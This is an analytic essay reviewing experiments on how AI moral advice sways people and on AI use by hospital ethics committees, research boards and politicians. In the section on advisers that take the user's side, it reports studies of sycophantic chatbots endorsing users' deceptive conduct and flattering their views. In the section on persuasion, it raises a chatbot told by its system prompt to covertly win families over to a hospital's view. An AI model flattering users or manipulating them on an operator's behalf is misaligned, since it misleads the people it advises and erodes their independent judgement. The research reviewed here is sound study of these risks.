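The advice changed people's judgments about whether to divert a runaway trolley onto one person and whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley. In the bridge case, it reversed the majority view. Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference.

When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. That figure alone proves little, because advice changes only some people's minds and many of the 80% were probably right. The judgments that participants thought they would have made on their own are more telling. Because the advice was assigned at random, these imagined judgments should have been about the same in every group. Instead, they leaned towards the advice each group had read,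 in most conditions nearly as strongly as the real judgments did. Many participants had evidently adopted the chatbot's opinion and believed they had held it all along. They were more willing to suspect that advice had influenced others, since only 67% thought the other participants would have made the same judgment without it.

Later experiments used more ordinary problems than the trolley dilemma and newer models than the first version of ChatGPT. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) separates trust from reliance most clearly, because it measured both in the same participants. In the first of its three studies, 189 people in the UK considered everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o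 had written four sentences of advice for each side. Participants believed that the advice came either from ChatGPT or from a man with a doctorate in philosophy, and then marked on a 100-point scale what the person should do.

People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly than people who read altruistic advice, whether they thought the adviser was a philosopher or a chatbot. But they rated the philosopher more reliable than the chatbot, and also more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic.

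The second study, with 490 people, gave some participants good reason to distrust the adviser. Participants first answered a dilemma, then asked their own questions of a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had made either helpful or useless. When asked about teammates who were not doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. AdviceAI then gave sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, and participants answered it again.

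The useless chatbot's record did not reduce its influence. The estimates imply that selfish advice from either version moved answers by about 18 points. Altruistic advice moved them by about 6 points when it came from the helpful version and 11 when it came from the useless one, but that difference could easily be chance. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants had rated the useless version's advice at −33, but the rating recovered to about zero after one reasonable answer. They seem to have judged each reply separately. This is a problem for any plan to base a committee's confidence in a system on that system's record, because people may not use the record even when they have seen it themselves.

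*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Regensburg, reports no meaningful difference between AI and human advisers in any of its four studies. The first study, with 1,168 participants and nine dilemmas of varying difficulty, included a group that got no advice, as a baseline for measuring influence. Advice to respect a moral rule reliably increased the number of people who did so. Utilitarian advice had little effect, unlike in the trolley experiment, where the case for sacrifice persuaded many people.

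The second study again found no difference between advisers, this time in twenty everyday dilemmas, some about people close to the person deciding and some about strangers. In the third, participants received advice from an AI and a human at once. Most followed the advice when the two agreed. When they disagreed, participants chose based on what the advice said and how helpful they found it, and showed no general preference for the human. In the fourth, participants made a decision before receiving advice, and were much less likely to stick to it if the advice opposed it.

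Wolff concludes that altruistic and rule-based advice is more persuasive than selfish advice, but Landes and colleagues found larger shifts after selfish advice. This difference may be partly because the participants in the Landes study started well towards the altruistic end of the scale, which left more room to move towards the selfish end.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports a similar result from two studies in Japan with 1,925 participants, though some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who most feared making a wrong decision were the most open to influence from both experts and ChatGPT. Trust in AI did not predict how open people were to influence.

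### Cadets who worked with a robot

Most of these participants spent a few minutes with their adviser. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a talking robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose between soldiers' and civilians' lives in a wartime scenario, with five options ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose once without advice, once after written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant more civilian deaths, and once after the opposite advice to protect civilians.

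Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation. The rate was 49% with the robot and 48% with the human, although several cadets advised by the robot wrote that a computer did not understand morality. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. When the assistant reversed its recommendation, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again, and 16 of the 30 returned to their original answer.

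With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the robot and human advisers. No group answered three times without advice, and everyone heard the two recommendations in the same order, so the return to protecting civilians may be due partly to reconsideration and partly to the second recommendation. One of the human-advised cadets could not remember who the adviser was. But a machine's moral advice clearly still influenced people after three months of acquaintance, and the opposing argument undid much of the first one's effect.

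### Whether the reasons do the work

Someone who moves towards advice may have been persuaded by its reasons or may just have deferred to the adviser. To distinguish between these explanations, Landes and colleagues ran a third study, with 663 participants, in which AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option. One group read the usual reasons. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma to keep the length the same. The last group read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price.

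The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons had no measurable further effect. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way, but the researchers had not predicted this result and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it looks good enough, and stop when they spot an obvious fault.

*Justification optional*, a follow-up by Krügel's group with 1,269 participants, also found that people accepted unexplained advice on a sacrificial dilemma as readily as explained advice, whether it came from a chatbot or a human. The group's explanation is that any advice offers an escape from an unpleasant choice. This fits Wolff's findings that advice made the hardest dilemmas feel easier and reduced people's sense of responsibility in less severe ones.

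However, the evidence that participants were deferring is weaker than it looks. They already knew the main reason for selling the laptop online, the extra $100, so AdviceAI's four sentences on the usefulness of money told them almost nothing new. A recommendation without reasons could also prompt people to reconsider the dilemma and find their own reasons, as the colleague's joke led the biologist to find her statistical mistake. In hospital cases, reasons often include something the staff have overlooked, such as how long they would have to keep forcing drugs on the 17-year-old. Such reasons might well persuade people even though the laptop reasons did not.

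### Advisers that take the user's side

An adviser can also influence people without changing their verdict. Sycophantic answers make users more confident in the verdict they already hold. An experiment that only counts changed answers would not detect this effect.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then tested the effect of such advice in two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. After talking to a flattering version, people were more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more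 and were more willing to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar effect on political opinions across three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbot more and considered it unbiased, but thought the disagreeable one was heavily biased.

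These ratings are understandable because people have little except their own opinion to check moral advice against, so an adviser that agrees with them looks accurate. This fits the strong link between agreement and trust that Myers and Everett found in their studies. Validation is also pleasant, and users who describe a quarrel usually give only their own side, so a sympathetic answer can seem fair on the facts given.

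This could do real damage in the case of the ventilated patient's children. If the daughter and the son each described the situation to a chatbot the evening before meeting the ethics committee, each might arrive with a more polished version of the view they already held, surer of it and less willing to listen. Each might also sincerely believe that a neutral party had confirmed it. The committee would miss this effect if it asked only whether AI had changed anyone's mind, because both would say it had not.

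### Arguments built to persuade

The chatbots in most of these experiments gave advice without particularly trying to persuade. Models that do try can be much more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because a sceptic could dismiss a change on a slider, which requires no sacrifice, as politeness towards the experimenter.

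Such effects can last. Landes and colleagues cite experiments by Costello and others in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the reduction had not changed significantly two months later. Moral opinions may respond differently, because conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can refute.

A model can argue equally well for or against withdrawing a ventilator, so these results give another reason to care who writes an adviser's instructions. A chatbot instructed by its system prompt to persuade families to accept the hospital's view could succeed, and the families might find the conversation helpful and fair.

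### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. Following advice is not in itself a mistake, so to measure the bias, researchers need cases in which the machine is known to be wrong, and medicine can supply them.

In a 2023 experiment on mammograms, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 46%. Even the most experienced made many errors that they would probably have avoided alone.

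Experiments on moral advice usually cannot test whether people catch wrong answers, because nobody can say which answer is wrong. Researchers' best substitutes are advice that contradicts itself, as ChatGPT's did on the trolley problem, and advice with plainly absurd reasons. People were swayed by the contradictory advice but rejected the absurd advice. But each participant saw only one of ChatGPT's contradictory answers, so they could not have noticed the contradiction. The errors that would matter most in a hospital fall between these extremes, such as a well-written recommendation that overlooks a missing consent or answers a more familiar version of the case. Researchers do not yet know whether people catch such errors in moral advice.

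### From volunteers to committees and ministers

None of these experiments on moral advice recruited practising clinicians, ethics committees or public officials. The cadets come closest, and they were students with an average age of 19 answering a hypothetical question. The radiologists were professionals, but they were reading images. The online volunteers typically received a small payment for spending a few minutes on a problem they would never face, and they were not accountable to anyone for their answers. The size of the shifts is therefore weak evidence of how much a committee would change its judgement.

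The direction of the difference is also unclear. A committee has more time, knows the patient and hears people who disagree. The cadets' second change of mind suggests that hearing the other side can undo much of an adviser's influence. But people ask for a consultation when they are undecided and worried about getting it wrong, and Ikeda found such people most open to advice.

Group deliberation may protect people from bad machine advice less than expected. In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow a computer's wrong instruction, and as likely to miss a problem that the computer had failed to report. A committee may do better, because it is larger and its main task is to argue. But if several members privately consult similar chatbots before the meeting, the group may mistake one source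 for several independent ones. Wolff's participants followed advice most when the AI's advice matched the human's, so a system whose advice matches that of the committee's ethicist could make it harder for anyone else to object.

Holding people accountable for the outcome seems more promising. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these participants showed less automation bias. A minister who must defend a vaccination order in parliament has a similar motive to check the advice. If the public assigns blame as Myers and Everett's participants did, it might also judge the minister more harshly for following a machine. That could make the minister more cautious, but it could just as well lead the minister to follow the machine without mentioning it. Institutions also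 give their members reasons to comply that online vignettes don't include.

The finding about self-knowledge is probably the most important one for committees. If people cannot tell how much a chatbot has influenced their judgement on the trolley problem, a doctor's sincere statement that the system was only one input is weak evidence that it was. If committee members each wrote down their view before consulting the system, the record would show its influence on them and help test its reliability.

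## Use by hospital ethics committees and clinicians

Hospitals already have people who give moral advice, so the need for an AI adviser depends on how well they do it. The best figures come from the United States. In *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021) drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals and, between March 2017 and September 2018, questioned the person most active in ethics work at each. They estimate that about 27,000 people performed 68,000 case consultations a year, nearly twice as many as in 2000. The median service handled three cases a year, and the busiest handled 750.

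| Beds | Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | Median cases a year | Services with no case in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–99 | 76% | 1 | 27% |
| 100–199 | 96% | 4 | 7% |
| 200–299 | 98% | 6 | 3% |
| 300–399 | 96% | 14 | 0% |
| 400–499 | 98% | 26.5 | 0% |
| 500 or more | 98% | 32 | 0% |

On average, 8% of a hospital's ethics consultants had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics, and 41% had learned it on their own, without formal supervision. Only 19% of hospitals formally evaluated their ethics service, down from 28% in 2000, and no hospital with fewer than 100 beds did. Most hospitals therefore have no formal evaluation of their ethics committee to compare with an AI adviser's performance.

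A low number of consultations does not necessarily mean that staff want more advice than they get. In the smallest hospitals, 71% of respondents thought that ethics consultation had enough money, compared with 32% in the largest. Small hospitals may see fewer hard cases, settle them informally, or fail to recognise them as ethical problems. If staff don't recognise a problem as ethical, an AI adviser would help only if somebody thought of asking it.

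Some clinicians avoid their hospital's ethics committee. *Ethicists Can Counter Clinicians' Perceptions of Consults as Unhelpful* (Kusterbeck, 2025) summarises a study based on interviews with 113 clinicians at three academic medical centres about end-of-life decisions. Those who saw little use in committees said consultations took too much time and work and might not produce a clear way forward. Colleagues could also ignore the advice, for instance by attempting resuscitation after an ethicist had advised against it. Some thought the committee cared more about protecting the hospital from lawsuits than about the right course of action.

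A chatbot would deal with the first complaint because it answers in seconds, including at weekends and on holidays, when the clinical ethicist quoted in *Was the Consult Effective?* finds it hard to respond as quickly as clinicians want. It would only appear to deal with the second, since a clear answer to a hard case may still be a bad one, and colleagues could ignore a chatbot at least as easily as a committee. Jordan Potter, who directs ethics at Community Health Network in Indianapolis, also told Kusterbeck that some clinicians call a consultation unhelpful because they had expected a rubber stamp. A sycophantic chatbot might well please these clinicians by agreeing with what they already planned to do.

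AI could enter this work by at least five routes, but there is little evidence that it has. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) described clinical ethics as largely unaffected by advances in AI, and ethicists have since published mostly predictions and proposals. Nobody seems to have counted how many clinicians or ethicists use AI for moral questions about patients.

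### Clinicians who ask a chatbot instead

A doctor caring for a ventilated patient on a Saturday night might type a summary of the case into a chatbot, which suggests a time-limited trial. She might then present the trial to the patient's son and daughter as her own idea and, if they agree, never call the ethics committee.

*Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024) describes the practice in its headline as already happening, but gives no figures on use. The article covers a test of ChatGPT's "moral competence" and the worries of two ethicists. The practice is still plausible because the tools are free and doctors can use them without telling anyone, which also means that hospital records would not reveal it.

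One of the two ethicists, Craig Klugman, is a bioethics professor at DePaul University who sits on a hospital ethics committee in Chicago. He fears that staff will use AI to bypass the committee, partly because they often dislike the ethicist's advice. An algorithm is easier to ignore than an ethicist, who writes a note in the patient's record and may argue back. The experiments on reliance suggest that people do not ignore chatbots much. But a doctor who dislikes an answer can reword the question until she gets one she prefers, and no one will see the answers she discarded.

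Klugman also informally tested a 2024 model of Google's Gemini on some cases. It handled easy ones, gave less certain answers as he added detail, and recommended an ethics consultation every time. The newer models that Mitsuyama and colleagues tested gave yes-or-no answers to all kinds of dilemmas when instructed to, so a hospital can't count on a chatbot to refer doctors to the ethics committee.

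Chatbots can also be wrong about who should make a decision, which matters because an ethicist can often answer that question within minutes. In the University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test*, five chatbots agreed that nobody should rely on AI alone for a decision about a patient, and their suggestions included leaving it to the ethics committee or the patient's doctors. The ethicist Kenneth Goodman objected that only a surrogate may make it, and that the law typically requires hospitals to find one among family and friends if the patient has not appointed anybody. The mistake would do little harm if the doctor then called the committee, which ought to know the rule, but more if she took the chatbot's answer as permission to decide by herself.

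Benjamin Krohmal, who directs the ethics centre at MedStar Washington Hospital Center, accepts chatbots for general questions and thinks they can help clinicians identify ethical issues. He wants clinicians to call an ethicist when the question is about a particular patient. Such questions depend on details, and a clinician who types those into a public chatbot shares them with a third party, which can violate the patient's privacy even if the clinician leaves out the name. A hospital could avoid the privacy problem by running its own system, but this would not address Krohmal's other objection, that ethicists often resolve cases by talking to people.

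### Ethicists who use AI for records, policies and drafts

An ethicist who receives a request could have an AI tool summarise the patient's record and look up the relevant laws and hospital policies. She would then meet the staff and the family, and afterwards correct and sign a note the tool had drafted. Klugman expected ethicists to use AI for most of these tasks (Kusterbeck, 2024, *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems*). In *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, an editorial in the American Journal of Bioethics, Stroud and Sharp (2026) said the opportunities already existed, but they too wrote about what agents "might" do and named no hospital where ethicists had adopted them. They find bioethicists more sceptical of such tools than other health professionals are.

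Ethicists have good reasons to want help from AI. In 93% of the services that Fox and colleagues surveyed, consultants often or always read the patient's record, which can be very long after weeks in intensive care. At the Veterans Health Administration, the American health service for former soldiers, ethicists had to fill in 26 data fields for each case. According to *Ethicists Make Changes to Improve Consult Documentation*, some avoided documenting cases altogether. The literature is also scattered. Kusterbeck reports that when researchers asked 95 ethics consultants and educators which references they used, they named 451 different ones.

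These seemingly clerical tasks can affect the advice. Suppose the ventilated patient's remark about the nursing home appears in one line of a nurse's note, among hundreds of pages about blood pressure and antibiotics. If the summary omits it, the ethicist may go into the family meeting without knowing that it matters. Stroud and Sharp wonder whether a documentation tool would catch subtle points of agreement and disagreement in a goals-of-care discussion. If a draft reads "the family agreed to a trial," that may be true of the daughter but not of the son, who merely stopped arguing.

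A draft also reflects a moral framework. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh of Baylor College of Medicine told Kusterbeck that in her team's experiments ChatGPT reasoned from the four principles unless someone asked for another approach. References need checking too. Klugman once asked a chatbot for the leading bioethics journals, and many of those it listed did not exist. Early models were especially prone to this, and search tools have made it easier to avoid. Still, mistakes are easier to catch here than in the other four routes, because the ethicist has met the people involved and signs the note. This use would be harder to defend if she stopped reading the record because she had the summary.

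### A second opinion on a finished recommendation

The committee could also do its work as usual and consult the machine at the end. Gavin Enck, a clinical ethicist at OhioHealth, argued in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* (2022) that patients and staff should want AI as a decision aid because it could identify errors in ethicists' judgment. In the same article, the bioethicist Fabrice Jotterand thought it unlikely that any clinical ethicist was using AI during consultations. Stroud and Sharp still describe this use as a future one. They imagine ethicists confirming a recommendation with systems like BAIA, which applies several ethical frameworks to a case.

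If a committee asks a chatbot to confirm its recommendation, sycophancy makes a yes more likely than it should be. The committee would do better to give the system only the facts and compare the two answers afterwards. For the ventilated patient, the committee might have recommended a time-limited trial while the system recommends withdrawal, on the ground that twelve days of ventilation were already a trial. The committee could then ask itself whether it had a reason for wanting more time or had just put off the decision.

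A disagreement can start such a discussion but cannot settle it. Klugman asks what to conclude from the quarter of cases in which METHAD and the ethicists differed, and there is no general answer without an answer key. Many consultations also end without a verdict that a system could contradict. Fox and colleagues found that services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases and described a range of acceptable ones in 50%. The first figure has not changed since 2000, which suggests that ethicists still give more directive advice than Frush and Curlin's account of the profession implies. When a service describes a range, a useful second opinion would address whether it left out an acceptable option or included an unacceptable one.

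### A stand-in where there is no ethicist

Fox and colleagues estimated that about 560 American hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had no ethics consultation service. In one of these, a doctor or senior nurse might work through a hard case with an AI system that asks for the facts, sets out the options and drafts a recommendation for the patient's record. Stroud and Sharp think future systems may particularly benefit such hospitals. Klugman said in 2022 that small hospitals without full-time ethicists were the most likely to buy an AI system instead of paying a person. Neither source gives an example of a hospital that has done so.

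An AI adviser might do the most good in small hospitals, where the alternative is often no advice, or advice from a self-taught committee that meets once a year. The system should be compared with that alternative rather than with the best academic ethicists, whom the patient would never have met. But a small hospital may also have nobody who can tell when the advice is bad. The lawyer Sara Gerke has asked whether tools that make moral decisions should have to undergo the same training as certified ethics consultants. Most human consultants do not meet that standard, though a hospital could fairly expect more of a product that thousands of hospitals might rely on than of one volunteer. A rural hospital could also get human advice without paying a salary by arranging to phone an ethicist at a larger hospital.

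### Predicting what the patient would have wanted

Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would have chosen, and estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance, according to the review *Predicting patient reported outcome measures*. An advance directive does not always help. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that even patients who wrote one often did not foresee the situation they are in. Preference predictors are meant to help determine what the patient would have chosen in such cases.

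Rid and Wendler formally proposed their survey-based predictor in 2014, and *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes the procedure. Researchers would ask many people about their age, education, religion, health, values and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then find the people most like the patient and estimate the probability that she would have wanted a given treatment.

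Critics object that this kind of evidence comes from other people, not the patient. Two widows of the same age, faith and education would get the same prediction, even if one dreads dependence and the other would accept almost any life that let her see her grandchildren. The prediction might be right about the first widow, but it would not be based on her reasons. If respecting autonomy means letting a person's values guide her treatment, a correct guess based on other people's choices is not enough. Marchegiani makes this point about predictions from race, age and socioeconomic status.

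In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed the personalised version in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They describe it as a "digital psychological twin". In a hospital, a doctor might first confirm that a patient cannot decide and left no directive. If her children agreed to hand over her letters and emails, technicians would fine-tune an LLM on them. The doctor would ask the model about ventilation and take the answer to the children, who would discuss it and decide. In 2026, Earp and colleagues reviewed all the published criticisms they knew of and accepted that some had weight, but concluded that none ruled out developing such a predictor.

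The reply answers the objection only as far as the patient's own words determine the prediction. A fine-tuned LLM still contains patterns from the writing of millions of other people, and these will fill any gaps in her letters. Running the model with and without the letters would give some idea of how much they contributed. Human surrogates generalise as well. The son who reasons that a woman who fought cancer would fight again relies on a belief about what fighters are like, but the doctor can ask him why he thinks it applies to his mother.

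It is also worth working out how much a predictor would add. Suppose that a surrogate is right 68% of the time, a rate that surrogates rarely exceed according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), and that a predictor is right 70% of the time, about as often as the early prototype. Suppose too that there are two options, equally likely at the outset, and that the two make their mistakes independently. If they agree, the chance that they are right is

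$$\frac{0.68 \times 0.70}{0.68 \times 0.70 + 0.32 \times 0.30} \approx 0.83$$

When the predictor and the surrogate disagree, which would happen in about 43% of cases, the predictor is right 52% of the time. A predictor of this quality could therefore reassure a surrogate who already had a view, but would give her almost no reason to change it. It would help more with the ventilated patient, whose daughter and son disagree. If they are equally reliable, their views cancel out and leave the predictor's 70% accuracy, which still means a 30% chance of being wrong about whether she wanted to live on a ventilator. In practice, the predictor and the children would probably make some of the same mistakes, because her letters and their memories have the same source, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence.

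Accuracy could also differ between groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, because of historical mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on such orders could not distinguish a patient who wants every treatment from one who fears doctors will give up on her too soon. The second patient might choose differently with a doctor she trusted.

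Hospitals do not appear to use preference predictors yet, but researchers have begun to ask doctors about them. Benzinger and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 200 anaesthetists and 200 internists in Germany. In such surveys, respondents give their views on a tool they have to imagine.

### Research ethics committees

Researchers have also tested LLMs on the documents that research ethics committees review. In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2024) report that LLMs identified errors in some key elements of research protocols. Prompting the models several times improved their output on risks to participants, ways to reduce those risks, and whether a placebo group was suitable. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan suggest using LLMs to screen proposals before the committee meets.

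*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) collects more ambitious proposals for LLMs that would compare a protocol with regulations and past decisions, or write a preliminary review with precedents and an assessment of risks and benefits. Following past decisions would help researchers who want equal treatment, but it would also repeat any mistakes in those decisions. *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents a prototype for the social sciences and humanities, notes that nobody has suggested automating ethics review completely. It also notes that an LLM may read the same proposal differently each time, though human reviewers vary as well, and that committee members may be unwilling even to try such tools.

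It is also unclear how much review boards use AI. A Medical Ethics Advisor (2025) headline says American boards will use AI "soon", while the summary beneath it says they are increasingly doing so. Screening seems fairly safe as long as it only adds to the committee's list of questions, because the researcher can resolve a false alarm with a few emails. The danger is that busy members will stop looking for problems the screening has not flagged.

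### What a consultation does besides producing advice

The fullest collection of arguments about AI in clinical ethics is a systematic review, Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* It covers 44 papers and sorts most of their arguments by the four principles:

| Principle | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
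| Autonomy | More patients who cannot decide would get the treatment they want. | Predictions reduce a person to correlations, and preferences change. |
| Beneficence | Staff and families get evidence and support, even in small hospitals. | A good algorithm can fail in the individual case, and it lacks empathy and a grasp of context. |
| Nonmaleficence | Surrogates carry less of the burden. | Surrogates suffer more if the AI disagrees with them, and staff lose ethical sensitivity. |
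| Justice | Assessments become less biased. | Training data reproduce old biases, and hospitals could tune predictions to suit their budgets. |

Several of these pairs are opposite predictions about the same thing. Researchers could test, for example, whether a predictor relieves or distresses surrogates by giving it to some families and not to others. But only one of the 44 papers was based on empirical research, and METHAD was the only one of the five tools they discussed that had been built, and only as a proof of concept. The literature search dates from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, so the papers are mostly about preference predictors and METHAD, with little about advisers that anyone can argue with.

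Krohmal told Kusterbeck that talking to patients, their representatives and the clinical team very often resolves disagreements that had seemed entrenched, or turns up facts that change the original question. Ann Heesters, an ethicist at University Health Network in Toronto, similarly says many cases are not mainly about the issue that prompted the call. The four principles don't capture this well. If both ethicists are right, a system that gives excellent advice on the case as the doctor describes it may be answering the wrong question.

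This could happen in the case of the ventilated patient. A system would probably count her remark that she would never want to live like that as evidence against ventilation. An ethicist might ask the daughter what her mother had seen that day, and learn that a resident had called for help for twenty minutes while nobody came. The remark would then be about neglect as much as disability. The son, hearing the story for the first time, might say he cannot bear the thought of having agreed to his mother's death without a chance to say goodbye. Everyone might then accept a short trial with both children at the bedside, although no new principle or medical fact has come up.

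An LLM could ask the daughter the same question. Stroud and Sharp suggest that conversational agents might gather the accounts of the people involved or clarify a patient's values, and some relatives may tell a machine things they would hide from hospital staff. It is less clear whether an LLM could also get an angry brother and sister to listen to each other, and nobody seems to have tested this in a hospital.

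Human consultations also often lack this kind of conversation. In Fox and colleagues' survey, 70% of services often or always talked individually with patients or relatives, but only 46% often or always held group meetings that included the family. More than a third did not regularly see the patient. If AI saves an ethicist two hours of paperwork, the ethicist could spend that time with the family. But a committee member with another full-time job might read the AI summary and decide a visit is unnecessary.

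## Use by politicians and officials

A doctor who calls the ethics committee knows that she is asking a moral question, whereas politicians and officials mostly ask chatbots for the best policy, the strongest argument or a summary of the evidence. The answer to any of these can contain moral advice that nobody requested. For example, choosing the best policy requires deciding whose interests count and how much.

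### Moral advice under other names

Suppose the vaccine minister's adviser asks a chatbot for the best order of vaccination, and it replies that the over-75s should go first because this will save the most lives. The reply relies partly on a factual estimate that vaccinating the over-75s first averts about 4,000 deaths and vaccinating the workers first about 2,500. Epidemiologists can check those numbers, and if vaccinating the workers first would actually avert 4,500 deaths, the advice should change. The reply also relies on the moral assumption that the number of deaths is what matters, which epidemiologists cannot check.

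The table below keeps the estimates fixed and changes only what is counted. It assumes that the people saved by the first order would live another 8 years on average, and those saved by the second another 20. For simplicity, it also assumes that everyone in the second group is poor and nobody in the first is.

| What counts | Over-75s first | Workers first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each death averted | 4,000 | 2,500 | Over-75s first |
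| Each year of life saved | 32,000 | 50,000 | Workers first |
| Each death averted, with poor people counting double | 4,000 | 5,000 | Workers first |

The workers come first if each life in their group counts for more than 1.6 times as much as a life in the other group, since 4,000 divided by 2,500 is 1.6. A minister who sees only the verdict cannot know that it depends on this number. Her adviser would do better to ask first what each order would achieve, and then which order each way of counting favours. Even the answer to the first, factual question may involve moral choices, such as whether to count deaths over three months or a year, and whether to include migrants without papers.

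AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that monitors the use of algorithms, describes a possible real example in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs on countries with which it thought the United States had unfair trade imbalances. Observers worked out the formula behind the tariffs and found that several chatbots gave the same one when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove a connection, and the formula is simple enough for officials to have thought of it themselves. But the case illustrates how a technical question can conceal a moral one. The formula produced high tariffs on some very poor countries that buy little from the United States, and someone who asks only how to remove a deficit may not consider how the tariffs would affect those countries.

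Political advice from AI can also leave out morality. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Political Decision-Making* (2025) includes a basic experiment on the decisions an AI might suggest, and concludes that, for now, such advice may be closest to Machiavelli, with a focus on goals such as keeping power and little attention to moral dilemmas. One experiment cannot establish how chatbots advise politicians in general. A politician who asks how to win will naturally get tactical advice, but she may mistake it for complete advice.

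### What politicians say about their own use

In August 2025, the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used chatbots, including ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, for a second opinion. He said he asked, for example, what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. His spokesman said Kristersson did not enter sensitive information. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University, objected that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT.

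German ministers have described similar habits. According to AlgorithmWatch, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in a speech that he had tried an AI tool on a bill for an "active pension", and that its suggestions had astonished him, down to the wording. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told Die Zeit that he often spends an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with chatbots, mainly Claude. He gives the chatbot unordered ideas, asks it to arrange them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and tries again, usually for four or five rounds.

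AlgorithmWatch then used freedom of information law to ask for the prompts that these politicians had entered in their official roles. Wildberger's ministry replied that he had not used chatbots as minister. The research ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the chancellery missed its deadline. The reply about Wildberger may be correct on a narrow reading of "official", for example if he uses a private account. But a minister who spends an hour a day ordering his thoughts with a chatbot is presumably thinking about his job, and if that use doesn't count as official, the law is nearly useless for finding out how chatbots influence him.

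The only minister whose prompts appear in AlgorithmWatch's account is Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. New Scientist obtained his ChatGPT prompts. His seven questions included which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what "digital inclusion" means. The government has since rejected broader requests as "vexatious", a legal ground for refusing those that would cause unjustified trouble. In Switzerland, the press has reported repeatedly on GovGPT, a chatbot for federal staff, but official websites do not mention it.

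Officials probably use chatbots much more than ministers do. Redbox, a tool that the British government built to summarise documents and draft briefings, had over 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. The government was winding it down by October, largely because departments could get commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants. These figures cover all uses, most of which may have nothing to do with moral questions.

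Kyle asked for information and publicity advice in his published questions, none of which is clearly moral. Kristersson's question about doing the opposite comes closest to a request for moral advice, at least if he asks it about something like asylum or prison sentences, but he has not published the conversations. Wildberger's habit may matter more than it appears to, because an adviser that arranges a minister's ideas and adds a few of its own is giving him considerations, which can steer him too. Merz's request for wording could also have moral content. The active pension lets people who work past retirement age earn part of their wages tax-free, so the wording determines who benefits.

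### Tests with a politician's name in the prompt

Training courses for officials often recommend giving a chatbot context, such as which minister a briefing is for. AlgorithmWatch tested whether such details change the advice. Its researchers wrote requests like those they expected officials to make, varied the names, sources and phrasing, and sent the variants to LLMs automatically. Other LLMs assessed the answers, and people inspected some of them.

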